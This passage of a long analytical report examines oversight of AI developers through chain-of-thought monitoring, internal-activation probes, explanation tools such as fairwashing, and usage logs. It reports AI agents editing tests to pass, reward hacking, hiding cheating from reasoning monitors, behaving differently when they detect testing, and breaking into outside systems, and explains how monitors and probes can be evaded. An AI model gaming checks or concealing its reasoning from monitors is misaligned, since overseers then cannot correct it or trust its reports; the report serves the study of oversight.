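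California's law protects some AI company employees who report dangers. A closer copy of the aviation system would let any employee of a developer report an incident to an outside body that removes the employee's name and cannot punish anyone. The body should probably not hide the developer's name. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so readers could often guess the name anyway. The public also has a much stronger claim to know which company's agent broke into a government website than to know which engineer noticed the break-in.

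## Monitoring a model's written reasoning

OpenAI's model wrote down questions about the ethics of downloading hospital data before it acted, so OpenAI could report them. This written reasoning, called the chain of thought, can reveal things that don't appear in a log of the model's actions. The developer usually holds the full text and decides how much of it anyone else can read.

### How the monitoring works

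Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a program that fails its tests. The agent writes in its reasoning that the fix looks difficult and that it could instead change the tests so that the broken program passes. It then edits the tests. Someone who saw only the edit might think it was routine work, but the reasoning shows that the agent was cheating.

The monitor is usually a second AI model that reads the agent's reasoning, often along with its actions, and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or ask a person to review it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning could catch cheating on programming tasks far better than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. The monitor could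 be a weaker model than the one it was watching.

A few months later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations explained why this works. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) attributes it partly to the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. For each piece of text it produces, a transformer passes information through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes something down and then reads it. Any long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

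Models also write out reasoning they don't strictly need, and monitors can catch misbehaviour in it too, though less reliably. Korbak and colleagues note that researchers have used written reasoning to spot when a model is pursuing hidden goals or has detected that it is being tested.

A model's written reasoning can mislead because it may leave out some of what drove the answer. If a harmful act takes little thought, the model may do it without writing anything incriminating. Even on a hard task, the model may write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing its reasoning down.

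But the reasoning doesn't have to be complete to be useful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this can still follow the work. For OpenAI, the important property is "monitorability", meaning how well a monitor can predict the relevant behaviour from what it reads.

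Models' written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the trend will continue as models become more intelligent.

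### Who can read the reasoning

OpenAI has hidden the full text of its models' reasoning from users, and shown them a summary instead, since it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Anthropic and Google initially let users read the reasoning of some models, but both moved to summaries in May 2025. Anthropic still displayed shorter reasoning in full. DeepSeek and other developers of open-weight models publish the models themselves, so anyone with enough computing power can run them and read all of their reasoning.

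Even with an open-weight model, users can read only the reasoning from their own runs. They can't read what the model wrote during its developer's safety tests, or what another company's copy wrote before an accident.

A summary is a poor substitute for the full text because the reader can't tell what it leaves out. A bank or other organisation that receives only summaries from its AI agent can't properly monitor the agent's reasoning itself, so it has to rely on the developer's monitor.

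Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company hid its model's raw reasoning mainly to avoid pressure to train the model to write more presentably. Some of the text would be embarrassing if users could read it. A secondary reason, he adds in a footnote, was to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the text. When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning, but did not say which mattered most.

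Korbak and colleagues had the same worry about legal and reputational pressure, and they made no recommendation on whether to show users the reasoning. The worry is a better argument for secrecy than the New York police or Meta had, because publishing a model's reasoning could lead the developer to change how its next model writes, whereas publishing a body-camera video does not alter the video.

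Still, the argument justifies withholding the text only from the general public. An outside evaluator who reads it in confidence creates much less pressure to tidy it up and is unlikely to pass it to a rival. Byrne made a similar point when Anthropic refused to show his committee METR's full report.

### Training the reasoning to look good

Much of a reasoning model's training consists of attempting tasks and receiving a score, usually from another model acting as a grader. Suppose the grader also reads the reasoning and deducts points whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can now improve its score by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. Training rewards both, and someone who later reads the reasoning can't tell which one the model learned. Baker and colleagues found that under this kind of pressure, a model can keep cheating while its reasoning comes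 to look clean.

Developers say they try to avoid such training. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process". Guan and colleagues write more cautiously that the company aims not to apply "strong optimization pressure directly" to the reasoning, which would still allow weak or indirect pressure. Some of that pressure may be unavoidable. Pachocki points out that models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

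OpenAI and Anthropic have also broken the rule by accident. OpenAI built a system to detect when graders see a model's reasoning, ran it on past training runs, and found that this had happened with several recent models. It shared a draft report with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, noting that Anthropic had made the same mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing their reasoning to graders in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

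OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores changed little. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

The remaining concern is that training suppressed rare but important statements. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. Redwood Research considers a hypothetical case in which the model wrote in 0.1% of those attempts that it wanted power, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be 15 in every million training attempts. OpenAI's measurements could easily miss such a small effect, but over a huge training run, the penalties might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning power. Redwood's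 reviewer guessed a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed this sort of statement.

Outsiders can't narrow this down much without knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which the company treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research found the report very reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" for anyone who assumes the company reports selectively.

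OpenAI looked for its own mistake, published it, invited criticism and answered the reviewers' most important questions in the final version, so this doesn't look like capture. But outsiders had little chance of discovering the mistake themselves.

Models have also become better at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI called their poor performance at this "good news", because it suggested that they couldn't disguise their reasoning either. By September there was less reason for reassurance. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the safety report for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quotes a test of this ability. For reasoning of similar length, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning that shows no sign of misconduct is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct from Astra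 than it would have been from Sol, though the result doesn't mean that Astra disguises its reasoning in ordinary use.

### Selected quotations

Developers built this kind of monitoring to watch their models, but like Tesla's crash logs, it becomes a way to oversee the developers themselves when outsiders depend on it. OpenAI has promised to publish monitorability results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, as long as the monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy.

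The simplest way for a developer to turn the record of a model's reasoning to its own advantage would be to quote from it selectively. Suppose the developer has a million samples of reasoning, and in one in every thousand the model declines to do something harmful and thoughtfully explains why. The developer then has a thousand attractive quotations to choose from, and readers can't tell that they are rare.

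OpenAI's recent disclosures, including the hospital case, don't fit this pattern. On 9 September, the company revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding examples of Astra reasoning about how it would be graded, including cases where it acted on that reasoning in ways that undermined the test. OpenAI has also released most of its monitorability tests, so other researchers can try them on other models.

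A lack of suspicious reasoning can mislead, just as a flattering quotation can. The system card reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. As with companies' incident counts, the drop could reflect weaker detection. Astra would also receive half as many flags if it misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitor caught it half as often.

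There is some reason to believe that Astra behaves better. OpenAI found that it was better at respecting security boundaries, and *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI also found that monitors which see only actions work better on Astra than on earlier models. But the commentary also makes the fair criticism that OpenAI took important evidence of Astra's alignment from the model's reasoning while admitting that this reasoning had become less informative. In its 9 September revision, six days after the release, OpenAI added that readers should consider the limits of its monitoring when interpreting the lack of observed failures.

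### Withholding the text from auditors and courts

A developer that wanted to withhold a model's reasoning from an investigator would have respectable excuses, since it already has good reasons to keep the text from the public. The outside reviews of OpenAI's models show how limited evaluators' information can be, but they don't show that anyone withheld the reasoning for self-protection. Redwood did not have the training figures, and OpenAI staff told Redwood's reviewer that one worrying scenario was unlikely but could not share why. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes system card passages saying that the UK AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and could not complete its tests of how well monitors can catch the model when it works as an agent.

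Courts may face a harder version of the problem. If an AI agent empties someone's bank account, the victim's lawyers will want the reasoning it wrote beforehand, just as the Benavides family's lawyers wanted Tesla's crash snapshot. The victim may have only the summary shown on screen, and a developer could hand over every summary without disclosing the relevant sentence in the original reasoning.

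The risk of copying is a weak reason to withhold the full text from a court, because a judge can seal it. Training pressure is a more serious worry. If a developer loses a lawsuit because of its model's reasoning, it has a strong incentive to train the next model to word its reasoning as guardedly as a lawyer would. But it would be strange to exempt companies from producing evidence because they might respond by spoiling future evidence. A better answer would be to restrict that kind of training and require developers to disclose it. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues more broadly that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that progress in AI must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it.

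### Using the monitor to justify a release

OpenAI came closest to shielding when it released Astra. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded in August with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which set out stronger safeguards, including expanded monitoring of models' reasoning. Before Astra's release, the company also promised to deploy the model "with additional chain-of-thought monitoring to rapidly detect and contain potentially misaligned actions", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

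OpenAI's system card for Astra, published with the model on 3 September, described "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". The monitor OpenAI uses in practice also reads the model's actions, which should make up for some of the loss. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths even when the monitor saw everything.

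OpenAI replies in the card that it considers the model's own alignment the main protection against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an extra layer. It also explains that its most worrying results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitor. And it devoted significant computing power to monitoring every use of Astra that involves tools, such as running code or browsing the web.

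This is a good defence against the charge of shielding. The company reported the decline in the overview at the start of the card, right after the paragraph on its new monitoring, so anyone who read that page learned about both. Someone who read only the earlier promise of additional monitoring would have been too confident. More monitoring of a less informative record may still leave people less protected than before. A developer that cites the monitor as a reason to release a model should state in the same place how much the monitor misses.

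### Outside access, error rates and training disclosures

Giving outside evaluators confidential access would get around the main argument for secrecy. The 2025 joint paper recommended that developers evaluate monitorability and report the results. Under the European code of practice for AI developers, this reporting becomes a filing to the European AI Office, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests sharing some sensitive measures only with auditors or key government officials.

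A filing is still the developer's own account, so evaluators should be able to read the raw text and choose the sample themselves, as the researchers in Gujarat did when they re-checked random pollution readings. They would also need more time than the UK institute had with Astra.

Even confidential reading can put some pressure on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in training, they may gradually favour models whose reasoning doesn't set off the monitor. An evaluator who complains about an alarming sentence could have the same effect. The developer should correct the behaviour, and the evaluator should confirm the improvement by testing what the model does rather than checking that the sentence has gone.

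Published error rates would help too. Developers should publish the share of violations a monitor catches and the share of innocent tasks it wrongly flags, rather than its overall accuracy, which can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks and commit serious violations in 100 of them. A monitor that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. A monitor that catches 90 of the violations but wrongly flags 1% of the other tasks is much more useful, even though it is right only about 99% of the time and raises almost 10,000 false alarms.

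In its basic form, OpenAI's g-mean² metric multiplies the share of violations the monitor catches by the share of innocent tasks it doesn't flag. The silent monitor scores 0 × 1 = 0, and the useful one scores 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89.

How well a monitor scores depends on how difficult the test is. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a UK AI Security Institute study, the same monitor missed less than 1% of sabotage attempts under one set of conditions and 23% under another. A developer that published only the first figure would mislead almost all readers, even though the figure is accurate.

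The developer can also change how it calculates the score, as OpenAI did in April 2026. In some of its tests, the company runs a model 30 times with an added hint and 30 times without, then checks whether a monitor can detect the hint's influence on the answers. When a hint has no effect, random variation makes it look effective about half the time, and the monitor wrongly loses marks for not detecting an influence. OpenAI now uses some of the runs to decide whether the hint had an effect and the rest to score the monitor.

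This change removed an apparent fall in monitorability during one training run, because the later results no longer counted as reliable enough to report. Guan and colleagues make a convincing case for the correction, and they published the code. But a less scrupulous company could use the same reasoning to discard results it disliked, so there is good reason to require companies to publish the code and the excluded results along with the score.

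Developers should also disclose any training that affects the reasoning. A system card could state how much of the training let a grader see the reasoning, what the grader rewarded and how the company checked for damage. Redwood Research cautions against focusing only on direct grading. Training a model on an earlier model's outputs may pass on bad habits, and rewarding polished answers can also change the reasoning behind them. Disclosures should cover these effects too, since they might well be larger than the effects of the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

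A complete ban on training the reasoning would probably go too far. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training models to be monitorable made them easier to monitor, including models whose monitorability had already degraded, though it is not yet clear whether the gains last through further training. It matters whether the training rewards reasoning that helps a monitor predict what the model will do or reasoning that merely looks safe, and outsiders can tell which only if the developer describes the training.

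OpenAI's promise to publish monitorability results lapses if the company stops treating the monitoring as important. The 2025 joint paper would similarly let developers stop once the tests clearly have no safety value. It is reasonable to stop reporting on a method that no longer works, but a developer could use this exception to stop just as its scores became alarming. Before it stops, it should have to publish the final scores and explain what will replace the monitor.

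## Dashboards and explanations of what a model is doing inside

When a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, a developer can try to read the activity inside the model instead. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability researchers have moved towards this kind of monitoring partly for that reason. The activity consists of long lists of numbers, which somebody has to turn into percentages, warnings or sentences before anyone else can use them. Whoever does this has a lot of control over what other people see.

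### How a probe works

The simplest tool for the job is a probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands at a time. A probe combines them into one score between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* contains one weight per activation, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for cheating, a researcher records the activations from many tasks where an agent cheated and many where it didn't, then adjusts *w* and *b* until the first group scores high and the second scores low.

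Suppose there are only three activations, *h* = (1.2, −0.5, 2.0), with weights *w* = (1.0, 2.0, 0.5) and *b* = −0.2. *w* · *h* = 1.2 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 1.2, adding *b* gives 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. This task sets off the dashboard's alarm if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9.

Now suppose the agent carries out 10,000 tasks and cheats on 100 of them:

| Alarm threshold | Cheating tasks flagged | Honest tasks flagged | Alarms on the dashboard |
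|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Raising the threshold cuts the number of alarms by more than 90%, although the agent cheats as often as before. The company would have a decent reason to raise it, because at a threshold of 0.5 about 85% of the alarms are false and somebody has to check them all. But a customer who sees only the falling count will think the agent has improved. The company would be controlling the measure, and the customer could detect this only by knowing the threshold and how much cheating the probe misses.

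### A dashboard for the user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used probes to show people what a chatbot had inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status (roughly, wealth). The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model from Meta.

The researchers had no real conversations with labelled users, so they used language models to play users of each type and generated 13,900 conversations. They added the words "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to the end of each one and trained probes on the activations at that point. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on synthetic conversations held back from training.

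The dashboard displayed the most likely category for each user attribute, with a percentage. Users could choose a different category, which shifted the model's activations towards it and made the chatbot answer again. These changes showed that the model's inferences about the user affected its answers. For example, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

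Nineteen people then tried the dashboard while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its inferences about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. The researchers did not ask participants about their wealth. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, though some of that gap could be chance, since there were only eight men and eleven women.

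Nearly half of the participants found biased answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got only eight days after setting his status to low. Three found that the chatbot gave more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Most participants were students or researchers, and the controls prompted them to look for differences, so the study can't show how often bias affects ordinary users. But it is good evidence that a dashboard can expose bias a user would otherwise miss.

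The probes sometimes correctly showed what the chatbot had inferred about a user even when the inference was wrong. One man complained that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that it had classified him as female. For oversight, accuracy about the chatbot's inference is more useful than accuracy about the user, because the user needs to know which inference the answers depend on.

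Participants' trust is more worrying. Ten of them linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had inferred their attributes correctly. But correctly guessing that someone is poor doesn't make the advice that follows trustworthy, and the Hawaii answer is a reason to distrust it. A company could use an accurate dashboard for shielding if its customers mistook accuracy for fairness.

### The same reading in a company's hands

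Seven participants raised privacy concerns, and three of them worried about targeted advertising. A travel company that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could easily hide the wealth score from customers and steer high scorers towards expensive hotels. It could also use the controls to make the chatbot treat every customer as rich. Using the readings this way would be redirection if the company had introduced the dashboard to protect its customers, and ordinary profiling if it hadn't.

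There seems to be no public evidence that any company sorts or targets users with readings of a model's internal activity, but the technology is close. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that its tool could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context gave clues to it. Researchers have also developed "production-ready" probes that help screen for misuse, and found that combining probes with other classifiers reduces both costs and errors, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. Screening for misuse is legitimate, but a company that can afford to probe every conversation for danger can also afford to probe every conversation for signs of the user's wealth.

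Companies also have easier ways to profile people, such as asking the chatbot to guess a customer's income or looking at what the customer has bought. A company that rents a closed model usually can't see its activations. But a probe would leave no trace in the conversation or the written reasoning, so a customer who saved both would find no evidence of it. An accuracy of 78% would be plenty for advertising, where a wrong guess costs the company little.

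### Fairwashing

Some tools explain a model without reading its activations. They build a much simpler model that makes mostly the same decisions, such as a short list of if-then rules, and present it as the explanation. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that because many simple models can imitate the original about equally well, the owner of a biased model could publish one that looks fair.

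The study measures the result by its *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the imitation and the original agree, and its *unfairness*, defined here as the gap between the rates at which two groups receive the favourable decision.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a bank for loans, and its model approves 300 of the men (60%) and 225 of the women (45%), a gap of 15 percentage points. The bank explains the model with a set of rules that imitates it. The rules reject 30 of the men the model approved, approve 25 of the women it rejected, and match it on everyone else. They approve 54% of the men and 50% of the women, a gap of only 4 points. The bank can truthfully say that the rules reproduce 94.5% of the model's decisions and treat men and women almost alike, even though the other 55 decisions account for 11 of the 15 points in the model's gap.

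Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program, LaundryML, that searches for such imitations. It looks for lists of rules that minimise

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules,

where error is the share of decisions the imitation gets wrong. With β at 0, the program simply looks for a short and accurate imitation. As β rises, the lists look fairer and imitate the original less well. The researchers tried 12 settings on each of two datasets and listed 50 models per setting. From those that were at most half as unfair as the original, they picked the most faithful.

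| What the original model predicts | Unfairness of the original | Unfairness of the imitation | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 (1994 US census) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| Whether an offender in Florida will reoffend within two years | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

The first imitation is quite convincing. Hiding that much of the gap requires changing at most 3.6% of the decisions, yet the imitation gets 9.2% wrong, so most of its errors probably occur because the rules are simple. An honest list of rules would make many such errors too, which makes the dishonest one harder to detect. An automated auditing tool ranked gender second in importance in the original and last in the imitation. The second imitation is less convincing because it gets a quarter of the decisions wrong, which an alert auditor would question.

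A single complainant is easier to satisfy because the explanation has to reproduce only one decision. The researchers took 2,634 women who had received an unfavourable prediction from the census model and whose cases resembled others that it treated unequally. For each woman, they found a set of rules that gave the same prediction and showed no unfairness among similar people.

An auditor could try to detect fairwashing by applying the published rules to new cases, since the 2019 imitations fitted the people who had complained slightly better than anyone else. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such explanations can also work for people outside the original group and for other models, and concluded that detection would be difficult in practice. Both papers show in the laboratory that fairwashing is feasible, but neither establishes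 that any bank or employer has done it.

### Explanations in a dispute

A bank can mislead a rejected applicant without a program like LaundryML. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial settings. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation, while a bank that expects a discrimination claim wants one that nobody can contest.

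A common kind of explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income €10,000 higher. In a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for every individual. All of them can be true, so whoever explains the decision can choose which to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have got them the loan. The bank selectively releases this true explanation and leaves out another, that belonging to the favoured group would also have got them the loan.

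The bank also chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model itself and the people the method compares the applicant with. In one of the researchers' tests, two models made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their explanations could differ even in those cases. In another, comparing a person with their own group instead of the whole population moved almost all of the apparent influence from one factor to another. A regulator would struggle to prove that any of these choices was wrong.

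Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. That seems right, but whichever explanation a bank prefers, an examiner can still check whether changing only a loan applicant's gender reverses the model's decision. They therefore advise examiners to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly on cases the examiners choose. This works as long as the bank lets examiners test the same model it uses on customers. Explanations can still help an applicant who only wants to know how to get the loan next time, provided the suggested change would work.

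In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that many interpretability methods, including probes, can produce plausible explanations of networks that are just random numbers and have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to predict social emotions. The obvious check for an interpretability finding is to run the same tool on an untrained network and see whether the finding disappears. A company that benefits from the finding has little reason to do this unless somebody asks.

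### Interpretability in safety assessments

A developer that publishes a safety assessment is more like the bank than the debugging engineer, because it is explaining its own model to people who might object to the release. Anthropic has used interpretability this way since at least 2025, when it studied whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called that work influential. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing as its main approaches and has no separate heading for interpretability.

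In its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later published. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both parts for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry real information. But the training does not explicitly require the description to be true or readable, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised it was being tested but had not said so.

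By November 2026 Anthropic was publishing figures based on such readings. For each transcript in an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools looked for signs of test awareness, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A 6 means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Anthropic reported that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

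The cutoff affects the figure just as the alarm threshold did in the cheating example. A transcript with a score of 5 doesn't count, even if the model recognised the test, and with a cutoff of 2 the share could only have been the same or higher. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the wording was confusing, that the results were incomplete, and that Anthropic barely estimated how test awareness changes the model's behaviour. These are fair complaints, but this isn't capture, because Anthropic disclosed its cutoff and published an increase that makes its own safety tests look less reliable.

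Outsiders could check part of the finding without seeing inside the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher tested Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5.2, on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The result comes from a single task and the researcher calls it very tentative, but it supports Anthropic's broader claim that these models are more sensitive to testing. To confirm the 43%, an outsider would need the transcripts and the internal readings.

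Outside investigators had even less to work with after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts. But they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). Nothing suggests that OpenAI withheld the model to protect itself. Access might not have helped much anyway. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". Requiring developers to preserve any model involved in a serious incident would at least let investigators try to examine it.

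Access matters more now that developers use these tools to explain incidents to the public. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. If only the developer can answer that question, it can choose among the available explanations, much as the bank does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises access to outside evaluators. If that access includes the model's activations, the evaluators could look for explanations that the company's staff had missed or preferred not to publish.

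### Training a model against its own probe

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect when a model is exploiting flaws in its training tasks to get a higher score. Goodfire presents them as a way to catch this quickly and at scale. A developer might well be tempted to go further and deduct points in training whenever a probe flags this behavior.

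Training on the probe's signal could help because the signal could distinguish an honest answer from a dishonest one when the two read the same. But as with training on written reasoning, the model could learn to cheat in ways that aren't detected, here by using activations that the probe doesn't pick up. In the three-number example, if training changes the second activation from −0.5 to −2.0, the score falls from 0.73 to 0.12. If the rest of the network can get the same information from other activations, the model may keep cheating while the dashboard shows a large improvement.

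*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the methods it examined for training a model to forget hazardous material appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Those methods didn't train against a probe, so the finding is only suggestive evidence of what training against one would do. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) included a section on the risk of "Goodharting" in training, meaning that a measure stops being informative once training optimises for it.

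A developer could keep some probes out of training and use them only for testing. This helps, but the test probes may rely on the same patterns as the training probes. Staff could also gradually make the test probes less reliable by favouring models that pass, as they could with a monitor of written reasoning. An outside evaluator's probes would be safer, particularly if the developer never sees them. Any rule on disclosing training that affects written reasoning should also cover training on internal signals.

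### Readable neurons and open models

Probes are easy to build, but they find only what their makers look for. A more ambitious approach is to study the network's own parts. For years, most researchers thought neurons, the network's small computing units, were too muddled to study one at a time. In one image model, for example, a single neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often trained a second model to separate the mixed concepts, and readers had to trust the choices made in building that model too.

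In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases and estimates that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these cases have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on the thresholds chosen and on what counts as a single job.

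Other work supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons can describe a model's computations about as compactly as the features learned by a second model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a model that read a short description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate that neuron. The task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix concepts.

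Most neurons are therefore probably readable, at least in the open models these researchers studied. This makes it harder for a developer to claim that only its own tools can interpret a network. However, in their second post, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, though better than a keyword search.

A developer accused of controlling the explanations could reply, with good reason, that the tools are public and anyone can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of their tool for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released code and a public demonstration of another method for reading a model's intermediate layers. With an open-weight model, a sceptic can rerun a published test, try another threshold or build a rival probe.

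But testing a tool on one model does not verify a company's claim about another. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated Lindsey's test of whether models can detect an artificial change to their own activations. The results across many models were messy, and Shiller notes that nobody outside the leading companies can directly assess the most plausible candidates for introspection. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong user (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's research but regrets that nobody knows whether its techniques apply to companies' unpublished designs.

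Publishing a model's weights doesn't settle disputes with those who deploy it. A bank may download an open model, retrain it on its own records and add instructions that applicants don't see. The public version reveals little about why the bank's version refused a loan. The applicant also can't recover the bank's readings of the model's internals from the day of the refusal, or the threshold the bank used.

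To test a closed model, an evaluator could write the probe, set its threshold in advance and choose the test conversations. The developer would run the probe on its own computers and return only the scores. This would keep the weights secret and prevent the developer from choosing the explanation. The evaluator would still need a way to confirm that the developer had run the probe on the right model.

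## Records of what people ask AI systems to do

A loan applicant who can't see inside a bank's model may still learn something from its log. An AI system's log typically records each prompt and answer, with the time and the user's account. If the system is an agent, the log may also list its actions, such as opening a file or sending a payment, and anyone who approved them.

Engineers need these records to trace failures. If an agent pays an invoice twice, the log can show whether the user asked twice or the agent misread the request. Developers also search logs for misuse, and some laws require companies to keep them.

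But a log of the system is also a log of its user. Suppose a payroll clerk works with an AI agent all day, and her employer keeps the log so that it can investigate mistakes:

| What the log records | What it can explain about the agent | What it also reveals about the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What instructions the agent received | What she is working on or worried about |
| Times | When a fault began | When she starts, stops and takes breaks |
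| Actions | Which files the agent changed | Which files she asked for |
| Approvals | Whether a person authorised an action | How quickly she checks the agent's work |

If an employee once asked the agent to help her word a grievance about her manager, the log also contains that request. The employer can't easily keep the information about the agent and discard the information about her, because both come from the same entries.

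### What EU law requires

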